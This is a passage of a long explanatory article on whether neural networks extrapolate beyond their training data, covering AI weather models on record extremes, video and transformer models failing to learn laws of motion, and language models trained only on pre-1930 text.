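The AI models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in a straight line with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme values in training. HRES's errors grew much less. The AI models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues found the same for 2018 and in different climates and seasons, and concluded, mainly from the pattern of the errors, that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, made the point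 more generally in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026): "Neural networks struggle to reliably extrapolate beyond their training domain".

### What an average forecast does on record days

Three replies followed, one in June 2026 and two in October. All of them start from the fact that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic models. They return one value for each place and time, and training with squared error pushes this value towards the average of everything that could happen, given what the model can know. (Unlike the constant that image classifiers drift towards, this average takes the current weather into account.)

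Suppose the best possible use of all the data gives a bell curve for the temperature five days ahead, with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38°C. Over many such days, that forecast would be more than 2°C too low every time the record fell.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature | Error of the 38°C forecast |
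|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 15.9% | 41.05°C | 3.05°C too low |
| Above 41°C | 6.7% | 41.9°C | 3.9°C too low |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | 4.7°C too low |

The error grows almost linearly with the margin, and the forecast never crosses 40°C, though one day in six does. The forecaster in the example knows the exact probability of every temperature, so the error does not come from extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that, for any distribution, an ideal average forecast is too low on days chosen because the outcome was high, and that raising the threshold for choosing them never narrows the gap.

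Scoring only record days also rewards forecasters who always predict extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts 41°C every day has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 3.6°C over all days, compared with 2.0°C for an honest forecaster. On record days, the exaggerator's error is only 0.9°C, while the honest forecaster's is 3.2°C.

This accounts for the shape of the error curve and the missing records in Zhang and colleagues' result, but not so easily for HRES's lead. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that HRES does not shrink towards the average as the AI models do, because it is one possible course of the weather. But if HRES were a fair draw from the same bell curve, its forecasts for the days when the record fell would still average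 38°C, because a draw made five days earlier does not depend on which days those turn out to be. They would be 3.05°C too low on average, just like the average forecast, and more scattered. A single run would forecast the right number of records, but often on the wrong days. For HRES to be closer on the record days, it must have had better information, a tendency to run hot, or a more favourable standard of comparison.

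### Zhang and colleagues' safeguards, and the choice of yardstick

Zhang and colleagues took several precautions against the dilemma. They reported errors over all weather as well as on records, to show that no model did well on records by exaggerating everywhere. They also compared precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) with recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast), since exaggerating raises recall but lowers precision. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down by multiples of their standard deviation, so that a model that forecast too few records could forecast more, and HRES had the better trade-off between precision and recall throughout. Lastly, they chose cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, comparing HRES with a version of GraphCast on days when both had forecast a record. HRES was again ahead, though on many fewer cases.

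These are serious precautions, and the dilemma alone does not undo them. The larger difficulty is the yardstick. Nobody measures the temperature of every 28 km cell, so forecasters compare a forecast with a reconstruction. In their main analysis Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting analysis, the estimate of the current weather from which each HRES run begins. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both. These are typical errors two days ahead, on the records that ERA5 identifies:

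| Records | Scored against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | HRES's analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES's analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES's analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model outperforms the other when judged against the data it resembles. The ranking by combined precision and recall reverses in the same way, as do the results for heat on days when both models forecast a record. Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES and the AI models against HRES's analysis, and HRES did better, consistent with the table. For wind, HRES has the smaller error on observed records whichever dataset is used, so that part of the original finding holds. The AI models also forecast too few strong winds. Two days ahead, GraphCast forecast 1,210 wind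 records on this grid, compared with 2,676 in ERA5 and 5,096 in HRES's analysis.

### Recalibrating the single forecasts

The June reply, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), assessed how much a forecast reveals about the coming extreme, regardless of whether the forecast value is right. It converted each forecast into probabilities based on what had followed forecasts of similar size. For example, if the record is 40°C and one in six days with a forecast of 38°C exceeded it, then a forecast of 38°C becomes a one-in-six chance of a new record. The only rule is that a higher forecast must not lead to a lower probability distribution.

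They then scored these probabilities on every day, using a measure that ignores differences below the record. With ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time on high and low records of temperature and pressure, and on records of wind and rain. So a forecast that is always too cool can still give good information about which days will be hot.

This shows what the forecasts could yield, because the team fitted the conversion on the same data it used for scoring. For one AI model and HRES, the team also fitted the conversion on 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the most extreme 1% of values, but the conversion lost more of its quality at more extreme thresholds. Parallel work on 2022 used the same ECMWF analysis to start and score every model. After recalibration, HRES was still best at short lead times, but not consistently best at longer ones.

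### Ensemble against ensemble

A better way around the problem is to compare forecasts of the same kind. Newer AI models are probabilistic. Like ECMWF's physics ensemble, they produce an ensemble of possible futures, and they are trained to predict the whole distribution instead of its average. In the example, a good ensemble of 50 forecasts would have about eight above 40°C.

A standard score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Over many days like those in the example, a forecaster who always gives 16% scores 0.13, one who always says "no record" scores 0.16, and one who always says "record" scores 0.84. Exaggerating the chance of a record doesn't improve the score, because the average includes the days without records.

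Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A day and a half before London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022, every member of the physics ensemble forecast a temperature below the one that occurred, while the AI ensembles gave that temperature substantial probability.

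The physics ensemble did poorly partly because its members were too similar, which a simple statistical correction can fix. After the correction, it entirely missed only 9% to 16% of records, about as few as the AI models, but it still had a worse Brier score.

The results also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. These figures use HRES's analysis. Against ERA5, the same AI models had mixed results, and in some comparisons the physics ensemble forecast heat records better. The two datasets differ on which events were records. ERA5 has 622,799 cases for the year and HRES's analysis has 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. Wessel and colleagues therefore scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was better than the physics ensemble's by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days.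 Its members missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. This is the best evidence in the dispute about heat because it doesn't rely on either side's own reconstruction to score the forecasts, though both reconstructions use station data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles in the same year on heat, cold and wind, two to ten days ahead. Their main score covers both the chance of a record and its size. It raises every forecast and observed temperature below the record to the record, then measures how far the forecast distribution is from the outcome. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold two days ahead. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

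For heat, the four models' advantage over the physics ensemble grew as the threshold became more extreme, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and most of the gain came from days without such heat. The physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, perhaps because its own climate differs from ERA5's. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. Even when the threshold was the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from fewer false alarms. For the other three models, over 40% of the gain came from records that occurred. Fewer false alarms improve a warning system, but they do not show that a network can extrapolate beyond its training data. For the most extreme cold, however, all four models forecast the events that occurred better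 than the physics ensemble did.

### Wind

AI ensembles are less convincing on wind. Three of the four beat the physics ensemble by 16% to 19% at the record in two-day forecasts, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. The gains shrank further beyond the record and at longer lead times, and at ten days two of the three were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble.

The same weakness appears in hurricane forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but its peak winds were still too weak. One possible cause is a limit on what networks can learn. A simpler one is that ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones because its grid is too coarse to show the narrow area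 where they are strongest, so even a model that copied ERA5 perfectly would forecast winds that are too weak.

Google DeepMind's next model supports the simpler explanation. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained it on both about 20 terabytes of gridded weather data and a 10-megabyte table of the observed position, wind speed and size of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. Its inputs were as coarse as before, but on storms from 2023 to 2025 its wind speed forecasts were more accurate on average than those of the US weather agency's specialized high-resolution physics model. The coarse data had contained enough information to estimate the winds, and the earlier models had lacked correct targets. As with the noise pictures for image classifiers, the fix was to change the training data, but here the new data corrected the outputs and did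 not extend the range of the inputs.

### Is a local record extrapolation?

Zhang and colleagues count an event as extrapolation if at least one variable is beyond its training range for that cell and month. This is Marcus's training space from the copying experiments, defined separately for each cell and month. It is a stricter condition than being outside the convex hull, but its relevance depends on how the network works. If a network learned each place separately, 40°C in London would be as new to it as an odd number was to Marcus's network, but a network that applies the same weights everywhere could have learned about 40°C from data for Spain or Iraq. A January heat record is also usually cooler than an ordinary July day in the same place, so for many of the 162,751 records, the training data already included hotter weather in the same cell.

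GraphCast shares its weights across the globe but also receives latitude and longitude, so it could learn patterns that apply everywhere or patterns tied to particular places. The Dubai and hurricane experiments suggest that it and FourCastNet mostly apply what they learn in one region to others. Sun and colleagues distinguish regional gray swans, which are unprecedented where they happen but have equally strong counterparts elsewhere in the training data, from global gray swans, which have none. They speculate that the network may represent similar storms from distant regions in similar ways, in which case forecasting Dubai's storm was interpolation within the network's internal representation.

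Zhang and colleagues found the AI models' shortfall nearly everywhere, in the tropics and at high latitudes alike. This could mean that each place has its own ceiling, since perfect translocation should remove the shortfall where hotter places exist. But it could also come from the selection effect in the 38°C example, which produces a shortfall everywhere, so the finding cannot distinguish the two explanations. Examples from other places are also of limited use, because heat builds up differently over moist English soil than over desert, and an event that combines familiar ingredients in a new way may have no close counterpart anywhere.

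On this reading, neither side of the 2026 dispute has tested extrapolation beyond all the training data. A fair score on local records shows that probabilistic AI models can usefully forecast values beyond those records, at least for temperature, but it doesn't explain why. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

The hurricane experiment does test extrapolation, and the forecaster's dilemma does not explain its result. Sun and colleagues also chose storms for their strength, which puts any averaging model at a disadvantage. But every version of FourCastNet had the same disadvantage, and the versions trained on strong cyclones, even ones from another ocean, did much better than the one that was not, so the difference came from the training data. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one deterministic model and one kind of storm, and Sun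 and colleagues do not rule out that other models extrapolate a little.

Most of the remedies that both camps discuss work around this limit. Physics-based models can simulate storms and heat waves stronger than any on record, and an AI model can then train on the simulations. The physics does the extrapolating, and the network only has to learn within a wider range. This will work to the extent that the simulations are right about weather that nobody has yet measured. Zhang and colleagues also suggest hybrids that keep some of the physical equations or include them in the training error.

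## Predicting motion: whether more data and larger models teach the law

Forecasters cannot collect more examples of record-breaking storms at will, but researchers can generate millions of videos of moving balls with a simple program, and they know exactly which law governs the motion. Simple mechanics is therefore a good test of whether more data and larger models will fix the failure to extrapolate.

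The view that more data and larger models teach a network the law of motion can mean three things. Scale might improve accuracy inside the training range, help a model handle new combinations of familiar elements, or give the model the law itself, which would then hold at any speed and size. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

A video generator receives the opening frames of a clip and produces the rest. OpenAI has described scaling up such models as a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training generators from scratch on simulated clips of coloured balls moving in two dimensions. (This is not the Kang who studied drifting predictions in image classifiers.) Each clip showed a ball moving at constant speed,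 two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball with some initial sideways speed falling under gravity.

The training balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. The extrapolation tests used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6, or both. The models received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29. The error is the average gap between the ball's speed in the generated frames and the correct speed. Reading speeds off pixels is imprecise, so even the simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010.

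Using more data and a larger model reduced error within the training range. On constant-speed motion, a model with 22.5 million weights trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022, while one with 310 million weights trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012, close to the minimum. Outside the range, the larger model's error was 0.427. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, so a hundred times the data brought no steady gain. A model with 456 million weights did no better.

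Motion at constant speed is one of the simplest problems in mechanics. As in the copying task, the model only has to repeat the speed it receives. The result for model size is more informative than the result for data, because the extra videos all came from the same range. A larger network might have had a better inductive bias, but this one did not.

Pretraining did not help either. Kang and colleagues took Stable Video Diffusion, a generator pretrained on general video, and trained it further on the constant-speed clips. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for the medium-sized model trained from scratch. They attribute this to the large difference between internet footage and plain moving shapes. The result is evidence against the idea that pretraining gives a model good inductive biases for any task, but it comes from only one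 fairly old model.

### Gaps and new combinations

The team also trained on only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. A ball that started at a speed between these ranges was then predicted to speed up or slow down towards one of them. Most of these errors disappeared when the team narrowed the gap, or filled in part of it without increasing the number of videos.

The result was different for collisions. The team removed square blocks from the middle of the grid of the two balls' starting speeds, and the error in these gaps stayed close to the error on the training range. It was large only outside the convex hull of the training speeds. This is probably because each ball's speed still appeared in training with other speeds of its partner, so only the combinations were new. In the constant-speed test, the missing speeds never appeared in training.

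To study new combinations more directly, Kang and colleagues used scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. The four other objects came from eight types, such as bars, jars and balls, which gives 70 possible sets. The team kept ten sets for testing, trained on some of the others, and asked ten people to mark videos that looked physically wrong.

| Sets of objects in training | Training videos | Wrong on familiar sets | Wrong on new sets |
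|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A model about a fifth as large, trained on all 60 sets, got 24% of the new ones wrong, so size helped as well. The experiment increased the number of videos and sets together, but the model trained on six sets already did well on those six, so more videos of them would probably have added little. The team recommends variety over volume. The standard is also looser than before, because the judges went by first impressions and nobody measured whether the speeds were right.

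Scale does improve predictions for new combinations, at least when it makes the training data more varied. But models still fail on some of them, and a red ball sometimes vanished after a collision when no training video had shown a red ball bouncing.

### Matching the nearest case

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4. When given a ball slower than any in training, the model sped it up. After they added mirrored copies of the training videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the three given frames. They conclude that the model imitates the most similar training case instead of applying a rule. A slow ball hardly moves in three frames, which may be why a mirrored video could be the closest match.

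With only speed varying, imitating the nearest case looks much like levelling off at the edge of the range, as a tanh network does. The experiments on colour and shape separate the two. The team trained a model on videos in which colour and shape always went together, such as red balls and blue squares, and tested it on the opposite pairings. A blue ball turned into a blue square immediately after the given frames, and a red square into a red ball, in all 1,400 tests. Similar experiments with other pairs of features gave a ranking:

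colour > size > velocity > shape.

When two features point to different training cases, the model keeps the one it prioritizes and changes the other. Videos with a single colour created no such conflict, and the model's predictions for them stayed accurate even at the extremes.

Kang and colleagues suspect that the ranking reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball of radius r changes an area of 3.14r², while turning it into the square that just encloses it changes only the corners, an area of 0.86r². To check this, they replaced the squares with rings, which differ from balls by a large central area. The ranking no longer held, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. So which cases the model treats as similar depends mostly on how the scene looks and little on its physics. The model ranks colour above velocity, even though the law of motion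 depends on velocity and not on colour.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly inside its training range without learning the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their previous ones. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays put.

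In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. To find out whether the transformer's inductive bias favours rules based on this state, Vafa and colleagues built an "inductive bias probe":

1. Choose a random linear rule that turns the state into a single number, and compute that number for 100 points on different orbits.

2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions for other points.

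3. Repeat this with 100 rules, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.

4. For each pair of points x and x′, compute

I(x, x′) = −(the average of (m(x) − m(x′))² over all the copies m).

The closer this value is to zero, the more similarly the copies treat the two points. The probe compares these values with those of a reference model that receives the true state. It does not score accuracy, since many rules fit 100 examples. If the transformer relied on the state, the two sets of values would agree, but they did not. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

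The team then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force between planet and sun, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula, to describe its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance.

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
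| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one distribution, so the differences may only mean that no short formula fits the model's predictions. In either case, the model did not learn Newton's law.

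The reference model shows that the task was feasible. It averages the two training examples with the most similar true state, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. Kang and colleagues found that video models also imitate similar cases. Inside the training range, this works if similarity means similar masses and distances.

The comparison is arguably unfair, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so its positions do not reveal m₁, whereas the reference model received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance varied within an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. Its formula was m₁/e^r, which is still not Newton's law.

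The likely reason is that training rewards only predicting the next position, which doesn't require knowing the force. The team ran the same kind of probe on the board game Othello, where a transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal.

Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly when they received an orbit with ten of its 450 force values and had to fill in the rest. The models were not told that the values were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. A network can recover the law of gravity from orbits with more help. Vafa and colleagues point to a graph network from 2023 that did so after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

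### Do the newest video models do better?

Commercial video generators train on far more varied footage than Kang and colleagues used, and falling objects are presumably well inside their training range. In *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), human voters judged the best models' videos consistent with gravity and with Newton's first law more than 90% of the time.

In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave video models a picture of a ball at a known height h, timed its fall t in the generated video, and computed the effective gravity 2h/t². Average effective gravity ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², against 9.81 on Earth. At 1.81 m/s², a ball takes 1.5 seconds to fall two metres instead of 0.64. The larger versions of two models, Wan and Cosmos, typically made balls fall more slowly than the smaller versions.

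A video has no ruler or clock, so slow falls alone could be a matter of playback speed. The team therefore dropped two balls at once from different heights. Since h = ½gt² for both,

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂,

and gravity, scale and frame rate all cancel. Most models violated this relation too.

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) compared the output of eight newer video generators with simulated motion. Their average position errors were 1.98 to 2.84 times the distance the objects moved, though some of that presumably comes from estimating depth from video. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Fast did best, with an error 25% below that of the open model Wan 2.2. Every model did worst on free fall, although it involves one object and no collision before landing. Models whose frames looked most like the simulator's had larger position errors. Jain and Wu could easily recover an object's position from Wan's internal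 representations but its velocity only weakly, and applying a law of motion requires both.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Without State*, tested generated videos against conservation of energy. A ball that starts from rest at height h₀ has v² = 2g(h₀ − h) at height h, so it cannot rise above h₀. In videos from nine models, balls cleared 43 of 49 barriers higher than their starting point. They cleared all 16 in videos from the closed models Wan 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and Seedance 2.0 mini, and two of six in videos from the older Wan 2.2. The closed models did better at bouncing a ball off three surfaces in the right order, succeeding in 12% to 24% of videos, while the open-weight models never succeeded.

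Li and colleagues also found that generated events stretch to fill the clip. Apparent gravity was 5.6 to 7.3 times higher in three-second clips than in eight-second ones, close to the factor of (8/3)² ≈ 7.1 that full stretching would give. Apparent gravity therefore depends partly on the requested clip length, but the two-ball relation does not.

Some errors come mainly from how video generators compress frames, not from whether they have learned the law. Most generators compress several frames into one unit, but a bounce takes only a few milliseconds. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Latent Clock* that two open models got all 224 test bounces wrong. In the team's own models, failures rose from 30% with no grouping to 66% with eight frames per group. Placing more frames around the moment of impact and training the compressor to preserve rebound speed reduced failures from 28.1%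 to 4.8%.

It is hard to tell how much the newest models have improved overall. *Physics-IQ* tests models on 66 filmed experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 29.5%, where 100% is the agreement between two real takes of the same experiment. But Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear instructions or stray movements in 57.6% of the samples. Their corrections changed the ranking of six newer models, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. On a different test, *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.69 and 0.68 for physics, well ahead of two open models. They scored higher, 0.95 and 0.98, for showing the right objects. The leading models are better at some physical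 tasks, but there is no sign yet that they follow a physical law.

Targeted data has helped more than model size in these tests. Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Wan model on just 100 clips of single falling balls, which raised its average effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The model also improved on two-ball drops and sloping planes, which were not in the clips, so it did generalize. But effective gravity in individual falls still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s², when it should be the same in every fall.

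## Anticipating discoveries made after the training data ends

Every orbit in Vafa and colleagues' training data obeyed Newton's law, but their transformer did not learn it. A more ambitious kind of extrapolation is to discover something that nobody knew when the training data ended. "Extrapolation" has a looser meaning here than in earlier sections, because the training range is whatever people had written down by some date, and there is no scale for measuring how far a new theory lies beyond it.

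### A transistor from 1930, relativity from 1911

lsusr's essay set a test of this kind: a GPT model would have to design a transistor from training data no later than 1930. Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947. lsusr thought the test fair because the field-effect transistor, which uses an electric field to control a current, dates as a proposal from 1926, the year Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for the behaviour of electrons. The model could also have the correct values of the physical constants. The rest would be logic and mathematics, which lsusr predicted GPT models would never manage.

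The early date makes the test easier to pass by accident, because Julius Lilienfeld's US patent on such a device came out in January 1930 and a model trained on patents might only have to recall it. Making a working device required knowledge that came later. Alan Wilson's theory of semiconductors appeared in 1931. Early field-effect devices failed because electrons trapped at the surface blocked the field, and physicists worked this out only in the 1940s, with the help of experiments.

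Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that "today's systems clearly would not be capable of doing that". By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and mathematicians had a theory of curved spaces, but no one had joined these into a new law of gravity. This test is harder than inventing the transistor because the model would have to replace a known law instead of applying one.

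### Models that stop at 1900, 1913 and 1930

Several teams have since trained language models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

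Talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two scored similarly on basic language and number tasks. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors in the old pages and a different mix of subjects explain some of the gap.

Their most direct test of extrapolation used Python, a programming language from 1991. They showed the old-text models a few example programs and asked for new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would solve 63% of problems. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given the code for a cipher that shifts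 each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That is a success with a language that did not exist in 1930, but the prompt supplied the syntax, and the idea of undoing an operation is much older than computers. The result combines familiar parts in a new way, like the new sets of objects in the video experiments.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. He asked it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's thought experiment of a person in a lift, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese news article on whether AI can make an Einstein-like breakthrough. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers failed, and many only imitated the style of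 old physics texts. Hla also released GPT-1905, whose training text stops just before Einstein's papers on the photon and special relativity.

The prompts gave the model a lot of help, since Hla chose phenomena that later proved important. But the failure is weak evidence about extrapolation, because GPT-1900 learned so little about its own period. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several such models about historical events. An answer had to include the correct year and a correct detail not given in the question. For events before each model's cutoff, a version of GPT-1900 trained to answer questions got 5.6% right, Luo and colleagues' own best model got 6.2%, and Talkie got 34.5%.

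### What later events cost to predict

Luo and colleagues' model has 7.24 billion weights and trained on 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries. To check that the cutoff held, they measured how predictable each of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 was for various models. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. The cost of the text is

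−log₂(its probability) / (its length in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one character. Text that the model can predict well costs little.

| Model | Text ends | Cost of events before the cutoff | Cost of events after it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Luo and colleagues' model | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
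| TimeCapsuleLLM (London texts) | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a modern model) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Talkie's surprisal for a 100-character description rises from 114 bits to about 160, which makes the later event about a hundred trillion times less probable. Llama's surprisal stayed fairly flat between 1700 and its cutoff, and its figure for later events is based on only 38 of them.

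The rise in surprisal at each cutoff confirms that the models had mostly not read about later events, but it does not measure foresight, because a description of a moon landing has high surprisal partly due to its unfamiliar words. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie's surprisal rose most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off, and they want to learn whether larger models lose accuracy more slowly with distance from the cutoff. A better test of foresight would check whether a model assigns lower surprisal to a true event than to a false one described in similar words and set in the same year.

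### Later text that leaks in

Any such test is invalid if the answer is in the training data. When asked who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Zhang Jiaxin reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first volume, so later volumes are dated too early. The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 leaked in through a series on mineral resources that began in 1882, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through a parliamentary journal that began in 1789.

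Leaks were rare. Under the looser of two standards, at most 0.9% of a model's answers about later events contained information from after the cutoff. But a single leaked page on semiconductors could invalidate the transistor test, and testing a model on a list of famous events is a poor way to find such a page. Later information can also enter when a model is trained to hold a conversation. According to the talkie model list, the developers drew the example conversations from etiquette manuals and encyclopedias of the period but then used a language model as a judge to improve the answers. Luo and colleagues warn that such feedback introduces modern habits.

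Using a modern model and hiding the names does not solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights chose which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, in three historical episodes and two invented ones. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, but in only 48% with the names disguised, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 100% on relativity either way, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. The model seems to have relied on recognition in the historical episodes, but the names also helped with the invented ones, so the names may have carried other clues.

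Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. In mid-September their announcement still listed the larger model as a plan, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), published that month, calls Talkie one of the largest models of its kind. No developer has reported a model that produced a major invention or theory from after its cutoff. lsusr's prediction has therefore not been refuted, but nobody has tested it with a model nearly as strong as today's best.

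### Three mathematical results from 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a cleaner test, because their answers can't be in the training data. AI models contributed to three major results in 2026.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows more slowly than n^(1+c) for every fixed c above zero. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

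The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture claimed that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that in July Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

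Uzunoglu and colleagues also record the third result, a finite-time blowup construction for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, and a solution blows up when a quantity such as the speed grows without limit within a finite time.

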